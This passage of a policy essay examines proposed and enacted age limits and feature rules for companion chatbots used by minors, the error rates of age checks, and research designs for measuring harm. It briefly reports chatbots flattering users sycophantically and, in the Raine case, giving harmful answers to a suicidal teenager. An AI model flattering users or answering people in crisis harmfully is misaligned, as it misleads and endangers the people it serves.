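Restricting a chatbot's features and restricting access to it can have much the same effect. Ambrose describes AB 1064, a vetoed California bill, as a ban on companion chatbots for minors, while Public Citizen lists it as protection from manipulative features. The GUARD Act defines a companion partly by behaviour, such as repeatedly expressing affection for the user, so a company could switch that behaviour off for minors and keep serving them. The dispute is then mostly about who has to prove their age and whether legislators can define the features.

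Ambrose thinks flattery can't be defined, because what one user finds polite, another finds sycophantic. She also cites research in which people preferred flattering models even when the advice was bad, and concludes that companies should keep the flattery and make it safe. The same result supports the opposite conclusion, since companies competing for users have little reason to remove a harmful feature that users like.

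### Earlier alarms about new technology

ITIF also argues that television, video games and social media all provoked similar fears. The psychologist Amy Orben gives the fullest account of this pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), which begins with a paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954 a psychiatrist blamed comic books for delinquency, and new laws restricted comics without ending the problem.

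Orben describes a cycle of four stages. A new product takes up children's time and the public becomes worried. Politicians gain credit for showing concern and pass the question to scientists. The scientists have no theory from earlier work on the last product, so they start again by asking whether the whole technology harms all children, and only slowly get to particular children and uses. Before they finish, another product arrives and the public worries about that instead.

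Chatbot research already shows some signs of this, such as its attention to how many teenagers have ever tried a companion chatbot. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to fix the known flaws of social media studies before a wave of AI studies repeats them.

Rausch told Fortune that scepticism based on past panics is justified, but that this time really is different. Critics answer that people say so every time. Neither claim is evidence. Orben's own account offers a better reply to the sceptics, which is that panics usually end because something newer comes along, not because research has cleared the old product. So the lack of worry about comic books today shows little about whether they did harm.

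The list of panics is also selective because it leaves out warnings that proved correct. In the 1970s, for example, researchers warned that lower drinking ages would kill teenagers, and crash records supported them. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for good evidence about chatbots, but they are not a substitute for that evidence.

### Who should have to prove what

The precautionary principle moves the burden of proof from the government to the company. Orben objected in 2020 that the principle is extreme, could delay useful technology and tends to ignore benefits. But she also took seriously David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society has adapted to it and controlling it is slow and expensive. She drew from him the idea of acting early on incomplete evidence, then monitoring the decision and correcting it.

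By 2025 Orben had made a more specific proposal with J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University. They argued for "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold for testing an intervention, according to the University of Cambridge. The threshold would fall further if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests. They say companies use the slowness of science to resist regulation while withholding the data that would speed up the research.

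Putting more of the burden on companies makes sense because only they can run studies large enough to detect rare harms. If a study follows n users and none of them suffers a given harm, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 users with no cases. Studying harms that also happen without chatbots, such as suicide attempts, takes a comparison group and far more people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a study, but no university could do it alone.

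The same arithmetic shows why After Babel's rule, "harmful until demonstrated to be safe", can't require proof that nobody will be hurt, since not even bicycles could meet that standard. A workable version has to state how much harm is too much and compare it with the harm of going without chatbots, such as the harm to a depressed 15-year-old who has nobody else to ask.

The case for precaution also depends on cautious choices being easy to reverse, and the older age limits suggest they are not. The drinking age of 21 that legislatures borrowed in the 1930s is the American drinking age today. Congress is still debating whether to raise COPPA's age from 13 to 14, 28 years after the law passed. Haidt argues for 16 in *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*.

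The drinking age changed in the 1970s and 1980s because each state set its own, and the differences produced evidence that could force a revision. COPPA's single national age has never changed. Differences between state laws help show which age works, although ITIF criticizes the GUARD Act for leaving a patchwork of them in place. The bill would still set a national minimum of 18 for companion chatbots, so no state could try 16. It has no expiry date or scheduled review, whereas Australia's law requires an independent review within two years.

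## Choosing the form of a chatbot rule and its age

No earlier age limit fully carries over to chatbots, so legislators have been designing new kinds of rules, most of which do not keep minors off chatbots altogether. The table lists the main ones, along with two that companies adopted themselves.

| Rule | Status | Age | What applies below that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, US Senate | Passed committee, April 2026 | 18 | No companion chatbots |
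| European Parliament resolution | Not binding | 16 | AI companions only with a parent's consent, and none under 13 |
| New York S9051B | Starts 1 January 2027 | 18 | Twelve features off |
| California SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | 18 | Reminders, and limits on sexual material |
| Italy's Law 132 | Passed 2025 | 14 | A parent must consent to the use of AI |
| British plan | Announced June 2026 | 18 | No chatbots made for sexual or romantic role-play |
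| Character.AI | From November 2025 | 18 | No open-ended chat |
| OpenAI | From 2026 | 18 | A filtered version of ChatGPT |

Most of the rules use 18, but one could bar a 17-year-old from every companion chatbot while another might only interrupt an evening of use. Choosing the right age matters more when the rule is more restrictive.

### Barring minors from companion chatbots

The GUARD Act is the strictest of these. On the day it took effect, companies would have to freeze every companion account, including adults' accounts, until its holder proved they were at least 18. A typed birth date would not be enough, and companies would have to repeat the check periodically. Each violation could cost up to $250,000. The law firm Covington (2026) reported in May that the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote.

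The U.S. Senate bill lists five findings about companion chatbots and minors but cites no study for any of them. The fifth describes protecting children from AI companions as a "compelling governmental interest", a phrase American courts use when deciding whether a restriction on speech is constitutional. Courts that apply this test also expect the restriction to be narrow, but the sponsors did not explain why safer chatbot design would be insufficient.

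A ban would be the right choice if companion chatbots harmed minors even when companies designed them carefully, and if the teenagers it excluded did not end up somewhere worse. There is some evidence on the second condition. The law firm CMS reports in *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) that after Character.AI barred minors, small developers set up services for the excluded teenagers and advertised them on social media, but it doesn't estimate how many teenagers moved. Unlike Character.AI's own rule, the GUARD Act would cover these small services, but they are cheap to build and a regulator would have to find each one.

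### Switching off features

New York lets minors keep using chatbots but requires companies to remove twelve features. The list in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) includes claiming to be human, claiming a personal relationship with the user, flattery, unprompted questions about emotions, encouraging secrecy, and sexual content. The features must also stay off for users who say they are adults until the company has checked their age, but users who say they are minors need no check.

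*New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul cited Adam Raine's death when she signed the law. Common Sense Media, which thinks nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots, probably had some influence on the choice of 18. The group worked on the bill with the bill's sponsor and the attorney general's office, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

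Experiments that changed only a chatbot's design would support this kind of rule if the safer version led to less harm. The Turkish maths trial provided such evidence for learning. For companionship, the only experiment found that young people felt closer to a warm chatbot than to a plain one after reading two transcripts, which does not show that the warm chatbot causes harm.

The rule's wording could make it fail. One clause forbids a chatbot to use personal or health information that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This weakens the appeal of a companion that remembers everything. But if a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot is not allowed to use that information to answer more carefully on Tuesday. A tutoring chatbot could not adjust for a pupil's dyslexia unless the pupil mentioned it again each day. Another clause prohibits "personal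 opinions" even when the user asks for one, so a chatbot may be breaking the law if it tells a 17-year-old its favourite poem.

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects that the bill would in effect ban minors from educational and general-purpose tools. The law doesn't require a ban, but it might lead to one. Ambrose cites Anthropic's finding that 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a company with a similar rate may prefer to turn minors away, as many websites did after COPPA. The outcome depends largely on how the attorney general enforces the law. The attorney general can also add features that simulate companionship to the list, so New York can respond to new products without passing another law.

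### Reminders and crisis referrals

SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, changes much less. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for minors or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. This duty does not seem to cover written sexual role-play without such an instruction.

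This would be enough if short interruptions changed what teenagers do, but Ambrose doubts that they do and compares such notices to the cookie banners that people click through without reading. A teenager who talks for two and a half hours every night would never see the three-hour reminder. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. Crisis referrals make more sense, because they reach people at the moment of danger. But the Raine case suggests that a referral may not make up for harmful answers in the same conversation.

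The extra duties apply only to users the company knows are minors, which gives it a reason not to find out users' ages. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports the same complaint from safety advocates about bills in other states, where a company may know that a user is probably a minor without having an account on which the user gave an age.

California's legislature has since passed a stricter bill, Adam's Law, named after Raine, according to Senator Padilla's office. According to an analysis prepared for the legislature before the final vote, companies could either check users' ages or give every user most of the protections meant for children. The second option would avoid age checks but restrict the product for adults too. The bill, *SB 1119*, also provides for independent safety audits.

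### Asking a parent

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. Fourteen is also the age at which Italians can consent to the use of their personal data online, so the number seems to come from privacy law rather than research on chatbots. China's internet regulator published a narrower draft rule in December 2025 that would require companies to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. In the US Senate, the CHATBOT Act would put children under 13 on family accounts with limits on time and memory, according to Ambrose.

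Requiring parental consent makes sense if parents judge their own children better than a legislator can and stay involved after agreeing. It protects children less if parents agree without looking or help their children get round the rule, as many did with Facebook. Requiring consent is also hardest on the many young people who ask chatbots for advice in secret.

### Barring sexual and romantic role-play

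The British plan has the narrowest target. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would be the first country to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. CMS reports that other chat apps would stay open to teenagers but would have to check that a user is over 18 before enabling sexually explicit features. Ministers are still considering other services, such as therapy apps.

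This rule needs the least new evidence because it extends existing limits on sexual material, but it would do little about emotional dependence. CMS notes that critics expect it to miss general companion apps and characters that users create themselves. A chatbot could still promise a lonely 14-year-old eternal friendship if it never mentioned sex. Britain's Department for Education already has stricter standards for AI products in schools, which warn developers against phrases such as "No one else will understand". British pupils may therefore be better protected when they use an AI maths tutor at school than when they use a companion app at home.

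### Rules that companies set themselves

Companies can act faster than legislatures. Ambrose reports that OpenAI predicts whether a ChatGPT user is a minor from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is active. Users predicted to be under 18 get a filtered version, and adults placed in it by mistake can leave by taking a selfie. Predicting age this way spares most adults an identity check and can catch minors who entered a false birth date. Meta requires a parent's approval before teenagers can use its AI characters.

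Companies hold most of the evidence that would favour relying on their own rules, such as how many minors their age prediction misses and what happened to users after a change. A company can also drop its rule whenever the rule starts to benefit competitors. That is a good reason for legislators to set a minimum standard, even where the best current practice comes from a company.

### Which chatbots the definitions cover

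Teenagers who use chatbots for companionship mostly use general-purpose ones, so a rule's definition of the chatbots it covers can matter more than the minimum age it sets. According to MultiState, most of the state laws enacted in 2026 exempt systems whose primary purpose is not companionship, which could exempt ChatGPT. California instead covers any system capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. The GUARD Act defines covered chatbots by their behaviour, such as expressing affection or responding to a user's emotional disclosures while simulating a relationship or "emotional interaction". New York covers nearly anything that holds an open-ended conversation.

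The table applies four of these rules to particular products. Some answers would depend on a court.

| Product | GUARD Act | New York | California SB 243 | British plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app with a friendly character | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if role-play is mainly sexual or romantic |
| General-purpose chatbot that comforts a teenager every night | Probably | Yes | Probably | Only its sexually explicit features |
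| Tutor that can discuss only maths | No | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| Shop's customer service chatbot | No | No | No | No |

The second row matters most. ChatGPT could count as an "AI companion" under the GUARD Act if it replies sympathetically to a 15-year-old who tells it about a breakup. OpenAI might argue that one such reply does not simulate a relationship, and a judge would then have to decide how many would.

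Ambrose objects that broad definitions treat a shop's chatbot like an artificial girlfriend, and prefers the tiered categories in a revised Senate bill, the CHAT Act 2.0. Shop chatbots are easy to exempt, and all four rules in the table do so. A product that both helps a child with homework and consoles the child is harder to classify. A definition based on purpose misses the consoling, while a very broad one covers the homework help too. Broad coverage does less harm in a rule about features than in a ban, because the child can still get homework help under a rule about features.

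### How many people an age check gets wrong

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and an age check that is right 95% of the time for both minors and adults:

- Minors flagged: 0.95 × 10 million = 9.5 million
- Minors missed: 0.05 × 10 million = 0.5 million
- Adults wrongly flagged: 0.05 × 90 million = 4.5 million

Nearly a third of the 14 million people it flags are adults flagged by mistake, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

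But no check is as good at telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old as it is at telling a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face estimation software in 2024, the average error on visa photographs was about 3.1 years. If the errors follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a standard deviation σ of:

σ = 3.1 × √(π/2) ≈ 3.9 years

The chance that the software takes someone of true age a for 18 or over is then:

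1 − Φ((18 − a) / σ)

This gives about 45% for someone aged 17½ and 12% for someone aged 13½. If the 100 million users are spread evenly over ages 13 to 62, there are again 10 million minors.

| Check | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time at every age | 0.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Face estimate, must look 18 | 2.7 million | 3.1 million |
| Face estimate, must look 25 | 0.1 million | 14.1 million |

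With a cutoff of 18, the software misses more than a quarter of the minors. It flags fewer adults than in the simple example, but about two-thirds of the flagged adults are aged 18 to 20. Raising the cutoff to 25 catches nearly all the minors, but 16% of adults then have to prove their age in some other way.

These figures are rough. Software may do better on teenage faces than on average, and worse on a dim selfie than on a visa photograph. Halving the average error would still leave about 1.5 million mistakes in each direction. Many chatbots probably have a younger audience than this one, which would put more people near the age limit.

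Ambrose cites a 99.3% success rate for the age estimation company Yoti with 13- to 17-year-olds, but such a figure means little without the cutoff. In the calculation above, the same software catches 73% of minors with a cutoff of 18 and 99% with a cutoff of 25.

Identity documents give an exact age, but some adults have none, and a document doesn't prove that its owner is the one typing. A 15-year-old can still use a parent's account after the parent has passed the check.

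### Privacy and free speech

The privacy objection to age checks is that chatbot users reveal things they would tell nobody else, and a document check could link their names to what they reveal. New York reasonably requires companies to delete age data immediately after the check, subject to other laws, and to offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The GUARD Act's protection is weaker. It would forbid companies to share or sell the data but let them keep it for as long as they reasonably need it to "maintain compliance", which could be a long time for a company facing repeated checks and large fines.

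Ambrose proposes that parents mark a child's device once, and that apps serving age-restricted content be required to check for the mark and block that content on marked devices. Adults would not have to hand over any information. The drawback is that apps would treat any unmarked device as an adult's, and the children who most need protection may have the parents least likely to set the mark.

The free speech objection, that a ban blocks lawful conversation, is easiest to answer for sexual content. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. That case concerned material that states could already keep from minors, so it gives little support to a ban on chatbots that talk about friendship or grief. Feature rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. For example, an adult in New York who refuses an age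 check can still use the chatbot, but it may not offer that adult an opinion.

### Access in stages

Nobody has adopted graduated access for chatbots, but legislators have already drafted many of the parts. A scheme could look like this:

| Age | What opens | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Chatbots in class, or on an account that a parent manages, with a time limit | Memory between sessions, characters |
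| 13 to 15 | An own account for questions, schoolwork and advice | Characters, flattery, claims of friendship |
| 16 and 17 | Memory between sessions, non-romantic characters | Romance, sexual content, rewards for daily use |
| 18 | Everything lawful | Nothing |

The youngest stage resembles the CHATBOT Act's family accounts. At 13 to 15, parents could still be able to switch off the account, as an earlier analysis of Adam's Law for the California Legislature described for children under 16. The limits for 16- and 17-year-olds could extend the Colorado bill Ambrose mentions, which targets unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged. All chatbots would provide crisis referrals at every stage.

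The order of the stages follows developmental research on reasoning and psychosocial maturity, not measured harm. The Turkish trial showed that using chatbots for schoolwork is not necessarily safe, so a staged scheme that allows it first would still need design rules for homework.

Stages would be worth the trouble if harm were concentrated in particular uses and fell with age or practice. But they could fail in ways that graduated driver licensing avoids. A company cannot tell a new user from an old user with a new account, so it couldn't reliably make a 17-year-old beginner spend six months at an earlier stage. A driver holds one licence, while a 14-year-old could register as 14 on one app and 19 on another.

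Narrow age stages also need more exact age checks than a single cutoff at 18. Face estimation, with its average error of 3.1 years, would place only about 30% of children aged 14½ in the 13-to-15 stage. Someone who knows the child, probably a parent or a school, would have to confirm the child's age.

### Why 13, 16 and 18 keep coming back

The age of 13 comes from COPPA and is cheap for companies to reuse. The CHATBOT Act uses it. The online safety package that the House passed by 267 to 117 in June also uses it, for a ban on private messages (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*).

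Sixteen is the default age in Europe's data protection law and the minimum in Australia's social media law. The European Parliament requested a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions together, so companions got the age that members wanted for social media. The developmental evidence for 16 concerns reasoning. It supports trusting 16-year-olds to use chatbots for information and schoolwork, where the case for an age limit is weakest, but it is a poor guide to how well they would resist a chatbot that claims to love them.

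Eighteen is the usual age of majority, so legislators rarely have to defend it. It is also the easiest age to check. The GUARD Act accepts, among other proofs, a government identity document, a bank account, and a phone or app store account linked to such a document, which many adults have but few 15-year-olds do. A limit of 16 would require legislators to find another way for 16-year-olds to prove their age, or to leave it to their parents.

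## Gathering the evidence that is missing

Legislators took the ages of 13, 16 and 18 from older rules because no study of chatbots showed which age to choose. Researchers could fill part of that gap within a few years, but they would need more than one study, because the six claims behind a minimum age each need somewhat different evidence. They range from the claim that access causes harm to the claim that the chosen age works better than the ages just above and below it.

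The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), which Amy Orben directed, is the most detailed guide to what research is feasible. It compares seven ways of studying how social media, smartphones and AI chat apps affect children. Orben's team rated only two of them, randomised trials and natural experiments, as highly able to show cause and effect. They estimated that a trial would cost £2 million to £4 million and a natural experiment study £500,000 to £1 million, and thought that simple versions of either could finish in two or three years. They found no reviews of how time spent on AI chat apps affects adolescents' mental health.

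| Design | What it could test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial that removes a feature | Whether the feature causes harm | Volunteers, a few months of use |
| Trial of giving chatbots up | Harm from access, benefits lost | People know which group they are in |
| Comparison at the 18th birthday | Harm from access at 18, whether the rule cuts use | No evidence about younger ages |
| Comparison of states | Whether a rule cuts use and harm after displacement | Other states are changing their laws too |
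| Staged rollout by a company | Small effects, differences between ages | The company controls the data |
| Long-term cohort | What comes first, what replaces chatbots | Users differ from non-users |
| Register of serious harm | Rare, severe cases | Useless without counts of users |

### Trials that remove one feature

Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a chatbot and randomly give half of them a version without one feature, such as memory between sessions, flattery or claims of friendship. Both versions would help equally with homework. After six months, a difference between the groups in loneliness, time with friends or difficulty stopping would show how the feature affects real users. In the existing experiment on warm and plain chatbots, young people only read two transcripts.

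Participants need not know which version they have, an advantage over studies in which people give something up. According to the UK government study, people who quit social media often believe they are doing something admirable and healthy, and that belief may itself improve how they say they feel.

An ethics board would rightly refuse to let researchers give children a feature the researchers expect to be harmful. Removing the feature for some children who already have it avoids most of this problem, because the comparison group carries on as before. Both versions of the chatbot would still need crisis referrals. The trial would also need staff who respond when a participant writes about suicide, and an independent board that sees the results as they come in and can stop the trial. From January, New York's law will prohibit the version with the feature for minors, so the trial would have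 to recruit in other states.

Consent is harder, because American researchers normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody. Asking parents would exclude many of the teenagers the research most needs to include. US rules let an ethics board waive a parent's permission where requiring it would not protect the child, as in some research on abuse. A board might do so for 16- and 17-year-olds in a trial that only removes a feature, but would probably refuse for 12-year-olds.

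Participants given a less flattering version of the chatbot can open another app that flatters them, which would make the feature look less harmful than it is. Researchers would need to record all chatbot use on participants' phones, not only use of the version they supplied. A trial of features is evidence for a design rule, and it supports a minimum age only if the feature harms younger users more or if companies cannot remove it.

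### How many teenagers a trial needs

The average effect of a chatbot is probably small, so a trial has to be large. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For an effect of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,570 people in each group. That effect would move a typical teenager from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 54th. The MIT and OpenAI trial had only about 330 adults using each type of interface.

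| What the trial should detect | Total participants |
|---|---|
| An effect of 0.1 | 3,140 |
| The same, if a quarter drop out | 4,190 |
| The same, if only half follow the instructions | 12,560 |
| An effect that is 0.1 larger at one age than at another | 12,560 |
| An effect that is 0.02 larger at 15 than at 16 | 314,000 |

The number in the third row is large because the instructions then change the behaviour of half as many people. This halves the measured effect, which quadruples the number needed. The number in the fourth row is large because the trial has to estimate two effects and the difference between them.

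The last row shows why it would be hard to choose an age by experiment. Suppose the effect shrinks evenly from 0.1 at 13 to zero at 18, or by 0.02 a year. Detecting the effect of 0.06 at 15 would take about 8,700 people of that age, but showing that it is larger than the effect at 16 would take 314,000, about 36 times as many. Researchers would need far fewer people if they fit a single trend through ages 13 to 17, but they would have to assume that the harm declines steadily, and the British data on social media suggest that it may not.

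### Giving chatbots up, or starting later

A trial in which people abstain from chatbots is closer to what a minimum age does. Half the participants would stop using all chatbots, or only companion chatbots, and researchers would compare their wellbeing, schoolwork and use of other apps with those of participants who kept using them.

Recruitment is the first difficulty. Orben's team cite a trial that asked families to cut their screen time. Few took part, even among those who had said they were interested. Families who want to cut down are more likely to join, and they may already be having more trouble than others. Stopping also has different effects from never starting. A teenager who gives up an AI companion after a year may grieve for a month, and a six-week trial would record the grief but miss any later recovery.

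The same team recommend considering trials that assign whole schools or classes, because a teenager who quits social media while their friends stay on it loses contact with them. If classmates' scores have a correlation of 0.05, a trial that assigns classes of 25 needs 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many participants as one that assigns individuals. Teenagers who stop using a companion chatbot don't leave a network of friends, so researchers could assign individuals and avoid most of that increase.

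A trial of delay would be more useful for choosing an age, and easier to defend ethically. Researchers would recruit families who plan to let a 13-year-old use a chatbot and pay a randomly chosen half to wait until 15. At 17, both groups would have used chatbots, but for different lengths of time and from different ages. If the late starters were better off, the delay would have had lasting value. If they had the same trouble as the early starters, only two years later, the delay would have just postponed the harm, as some economists suspected of the drinking age. The trial would take at least four years, and many of the children assigned to wait would start early.

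### The eighteenth birthday

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, and OpenAI gives a filtered version of ChatGPT to users it believes are minors. Both rules create a jump in access at 18 that researchers can use for a regression discontinuity study. They would need exact birth dates, records of use before and after the 18th birthday, and dated outcomes such as emergency visits.

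Too much else changes at 18. American teenagers finish school around then, can sign contracts and consent to their own medical care, move from children's to adult mental health services, and in most states are no longer subject to the restrictions on new drivers. Federal law also lets licensed dealers sell them rifles and shotguns. Any of these changes could affect the number of emergency visits.

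Comparing the jump at 18 before and after the companies changed their rules removes much of this problem. Suppose that visits for self-harm rose by 6 per 10,000 at the eighteenth birthday among people who turned 18 before November 2025, and by 9 per 10,000 among those who turned 18 later. School, guns and driving should affect both groups alike, so the extra 3 visits per 10,000 are the estimated effect of open-ended chat. This estimate would be wrong if something else about turning 18 changed at the same time, such as new age checks on pornography sites.

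Teenagers who had already given a false birth date gain no new access at 18, and few of the rest will start using a companion chatbot that month. If 5 in 100 of the whole age group start, and the chatbot seriously harms one in 50 of them, the group's rate of serious harm rises by only 1 per 1,000.

### New York and the other states

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a difference-in-differences study could compare changes among its teenagers with changes among teenagers elsewhere. A survey of New York's teenagers before the law takes effect would have to be done in less than four weeks. The federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey usually covers sadness and suicidal thoughts among high school students in odd-numbered years. Its data can show the earlier trend, but not how teenagers were using chatbots in December 2026.

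Many other states have also passed chatbot laws, so simply comparing New York with the rest of the country would set one rule against a mixture of others. Researchers should instead compare each state that passes a law with states that have not yet done so, and group the laws by what they require. The number of states matters more than the number of teenagers in each. Even with 10,000 participants each in New York and Ohio, a school closure or a cluster of suicides in one state could produce the whole difference between them.

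A company may also find it cheaper to switch the twelve features off nationwide. The study would then find no difference between New York and Ohio, even if the change had helped everybody. Researchers could detect this by opening identical test accounts for an invented 15-year-old in each state every month, asking the same questions and recording which features appear.

The tests would also show whether companies obey the law. According to the BMJ Group, Amrit Kaur Purba, deputy director of the British feasibility study, wrote in an editorial on Australia's early results that researchers must distinguish how well a policy works from how well it is implemented. She also asked for evidence on whether users move to other platforms. For chatbots, researchers would need to ask teenagers about every chatbot they use, including those the law exempts.

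### Rollouts that companies already run

Technology companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and keep whichever performs best. These tests are randomised trials that usually measure clicks or time spent. The UK government study suggests exploring rules that would require companies to collect and share totals for outcomes such as mood or wellbeing in these tests, particularly for children.

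Sample size would then no longer be an obstacle. A company with 10 million users under 18 could take an afternoon to recruit the 314,000 needed to compare neighbouring ages. It could also introduce a new protection to users in random order. If Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to a random half of its users under 18 three months before the rest, it would have produced better evidence on access than anything now available.

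But companies choose which tests to run and which to publish, and they rarely follow anyone who leaves. If a teenager quits because the chatbot upset her, the results won't include her. Consent is also a problem. Facebook caused an outcry in 2014 when it published an experiment that had changed the emotional tone of 689,003 people's news feeds without telling them. Outside researchers should approve the design and hold the results, and users should know that they may be part of a test, though not which version they have.

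### Following teenagers for years

A cohort study, which follows the same people as they grow up, cannot establish cause as a trial can. But it can show whether loneliness or heavy chatbot use came first, whether the answer differs at 12 and 16, and what teenagers do instead when they stop using chatbots. The UK government study favours adding better measures of technology use to existing British cohorts, because starting new ones would take too long.

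Asking teenagers how much they use a chatbot is not enough, because people are bad at reporting their time online and total time doesn't show whether they used it for algebra or romance. A better method is data donation, in which participants request their own records from a company and share the parts they choose. Born in Bradford, a long-running study of children in the English city, planned to collect TikTok data this way. But some TikTok records went back only a few weeks, and chat logs are much more private than a list of videos. The teenagers with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to donate them.

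In the United States, the proposed SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health. JCOTS notes that the same bill would stop states from passing laws on the matters it covers. The bill would therefore add one kind of evidence while ending the differences between state laws that provide another.

### A register that counts users as well as victims

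Trials and cohorts will miss most of the worst harm because it is rare. In Britain, doctors and patients report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator through a system called Yellow Card. Orben's team suggest a similar system for online harm, in which anyone could file a report and staff would follow it up to judge how serious the harm was and whether the product was likely to have caused it. JCOTS would have companies report incidents to Virginia's health agencies, including crisis referrals and bad answers to users in crisis.

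The number of reports alone cannot show which product is more dangerous. Suppose a register receives 40 reports about one chatbot and 10 about another. If 20 million minors use the first and 1 million use the second, the rates are 2 and 10 per million, so the chatbot with fewer reports has five times the rate. To make this comparison possible, companies would have to state how many minors use each product, by age and roughly for how long. Even then, a news story about one chatbot will prompt more reports about it and skew the comparison.

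Researchers could also use logs to compare each teenager's chatbot use in the week before they were treated for self-harm with their use in an ordinary week some months earlier. Because this compares each teenager with themselves, lasting differences in personality or family could not explain a change in use. But a bad week might have caused both the self-harm and the late-night conversations, and logs cannot rule that out.

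### Why deaths cannot be the main measure

Researchers could measure the effect of the drinking age by counting deaths. Counting suicides, the harm that legislators mention most, will not work for a state chatbot law, because the number varies too much from year to year without one. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 581 suicides among Americans aged 10 to 14 in 2020, 598 in 2021 and 493 in 2022. The national total for this age group fell by 18% in the last of those years, with no chatbot law and before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

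One state's total is far less stable. Roughly 1,500 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide in a year, and about 6% of the population lives in New York, so at the national rate New York would have about 90. Chance alone gives a count like this a standard deviation of about its square root:

√90 ≈ 9.5

In 19 years out of 20, the total would therefore fall between about 71 and 109 with no real change at all. A law that cut these suicides by 10% would save nine lives a year, and nobody could see it in the yearly figures. To detect the fall with 80% power, researchers would need N deaths before the law and 0.9N after it, where:

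1/N + 1/(0.9N) = (ln 0.9 / 2.8)²

This gives N ≈ 1,490, or about 17 years of records before the law and 17 after it. New York's suicide rate is below the national one, so more years of records would be needed.

Even a 10% fall is optimistic. If 12% of the teenagers who die by suicide had sought emotional support from a chatbot, the law would have to prevent five of every six of those deaths to achieve it. So if suicides did not change after a chatbot law, or fell in its first year, that would be almost no evidence about whether the law worked.

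More common outcomes are better, though each misses something.

| Outcome | Why it helps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits for self-harm | Dated records that do not depend on memory | Teenagers who never seek care |
| Loneliness and depression scales | Common enough to measure in thousands of people | Rare, severe harm, and dishonest answers |
| Trouble stopping, or lost sleep | Close to the dependence that legislators fear | Whether the teenager is otherwise worse off |
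| Time with friends in person | Tests whether chatbots replace people | The quality of the friendships |
| Exam scores without AI | Measures learning that students misjudge | Everything outside school |
| Answers to test accounts | Quick, and possible for every new version | Whether any child came to harm |

Emergency visits for self-harm are probably the best measure to use in place of deaths. If New York hospitals had 50 of these visits for every suicide, that would be 4,500 a year, and chance would move the total by only about 3% either way. A 10% fall would stand out if hospitals had not changed how they record self-harm.

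An evaluation should choose one or two main outcomes in advance, because a study that tests twenty will usually find an effect on at least one by chance. At least one main outcome should measure what teenagers lose under an age limit. There is little evidence yet on chatbots for emotional support. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), notes that as of November 2026 the Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Some companies report randomised trials of their own products, but experts cited in the Spotlight want more high-quality studies.

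### Who holds the data

Companies hold most of what these designs need. The FTC (2025) used its power to compel information for general studies and ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to answer questions about their chatbots. They had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land. Among other things, the agency asked how they test for and monitor harm before and after release, make money from engagement, and enforce age limits.

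These are the right questions, and the answers would show whether the companies have already run tests that bear on the six claims. But the agency's similar study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and didn't produce a report until September 2024, so a legislator voting in 2027 may not have the results of this one. The orders also left out the small companion apps, which are likely to attract teenagers whom the larger ones turn away. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that by late September 2026 the agency was investigating those companies over wider risks from AI.

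The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a more direct route. Approved researchers can request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to the public, including risks to minors. This applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and the threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, which leaves out most companion apps. A chatbot law could set a much lower threshold, or no threshold for products that admit minors.

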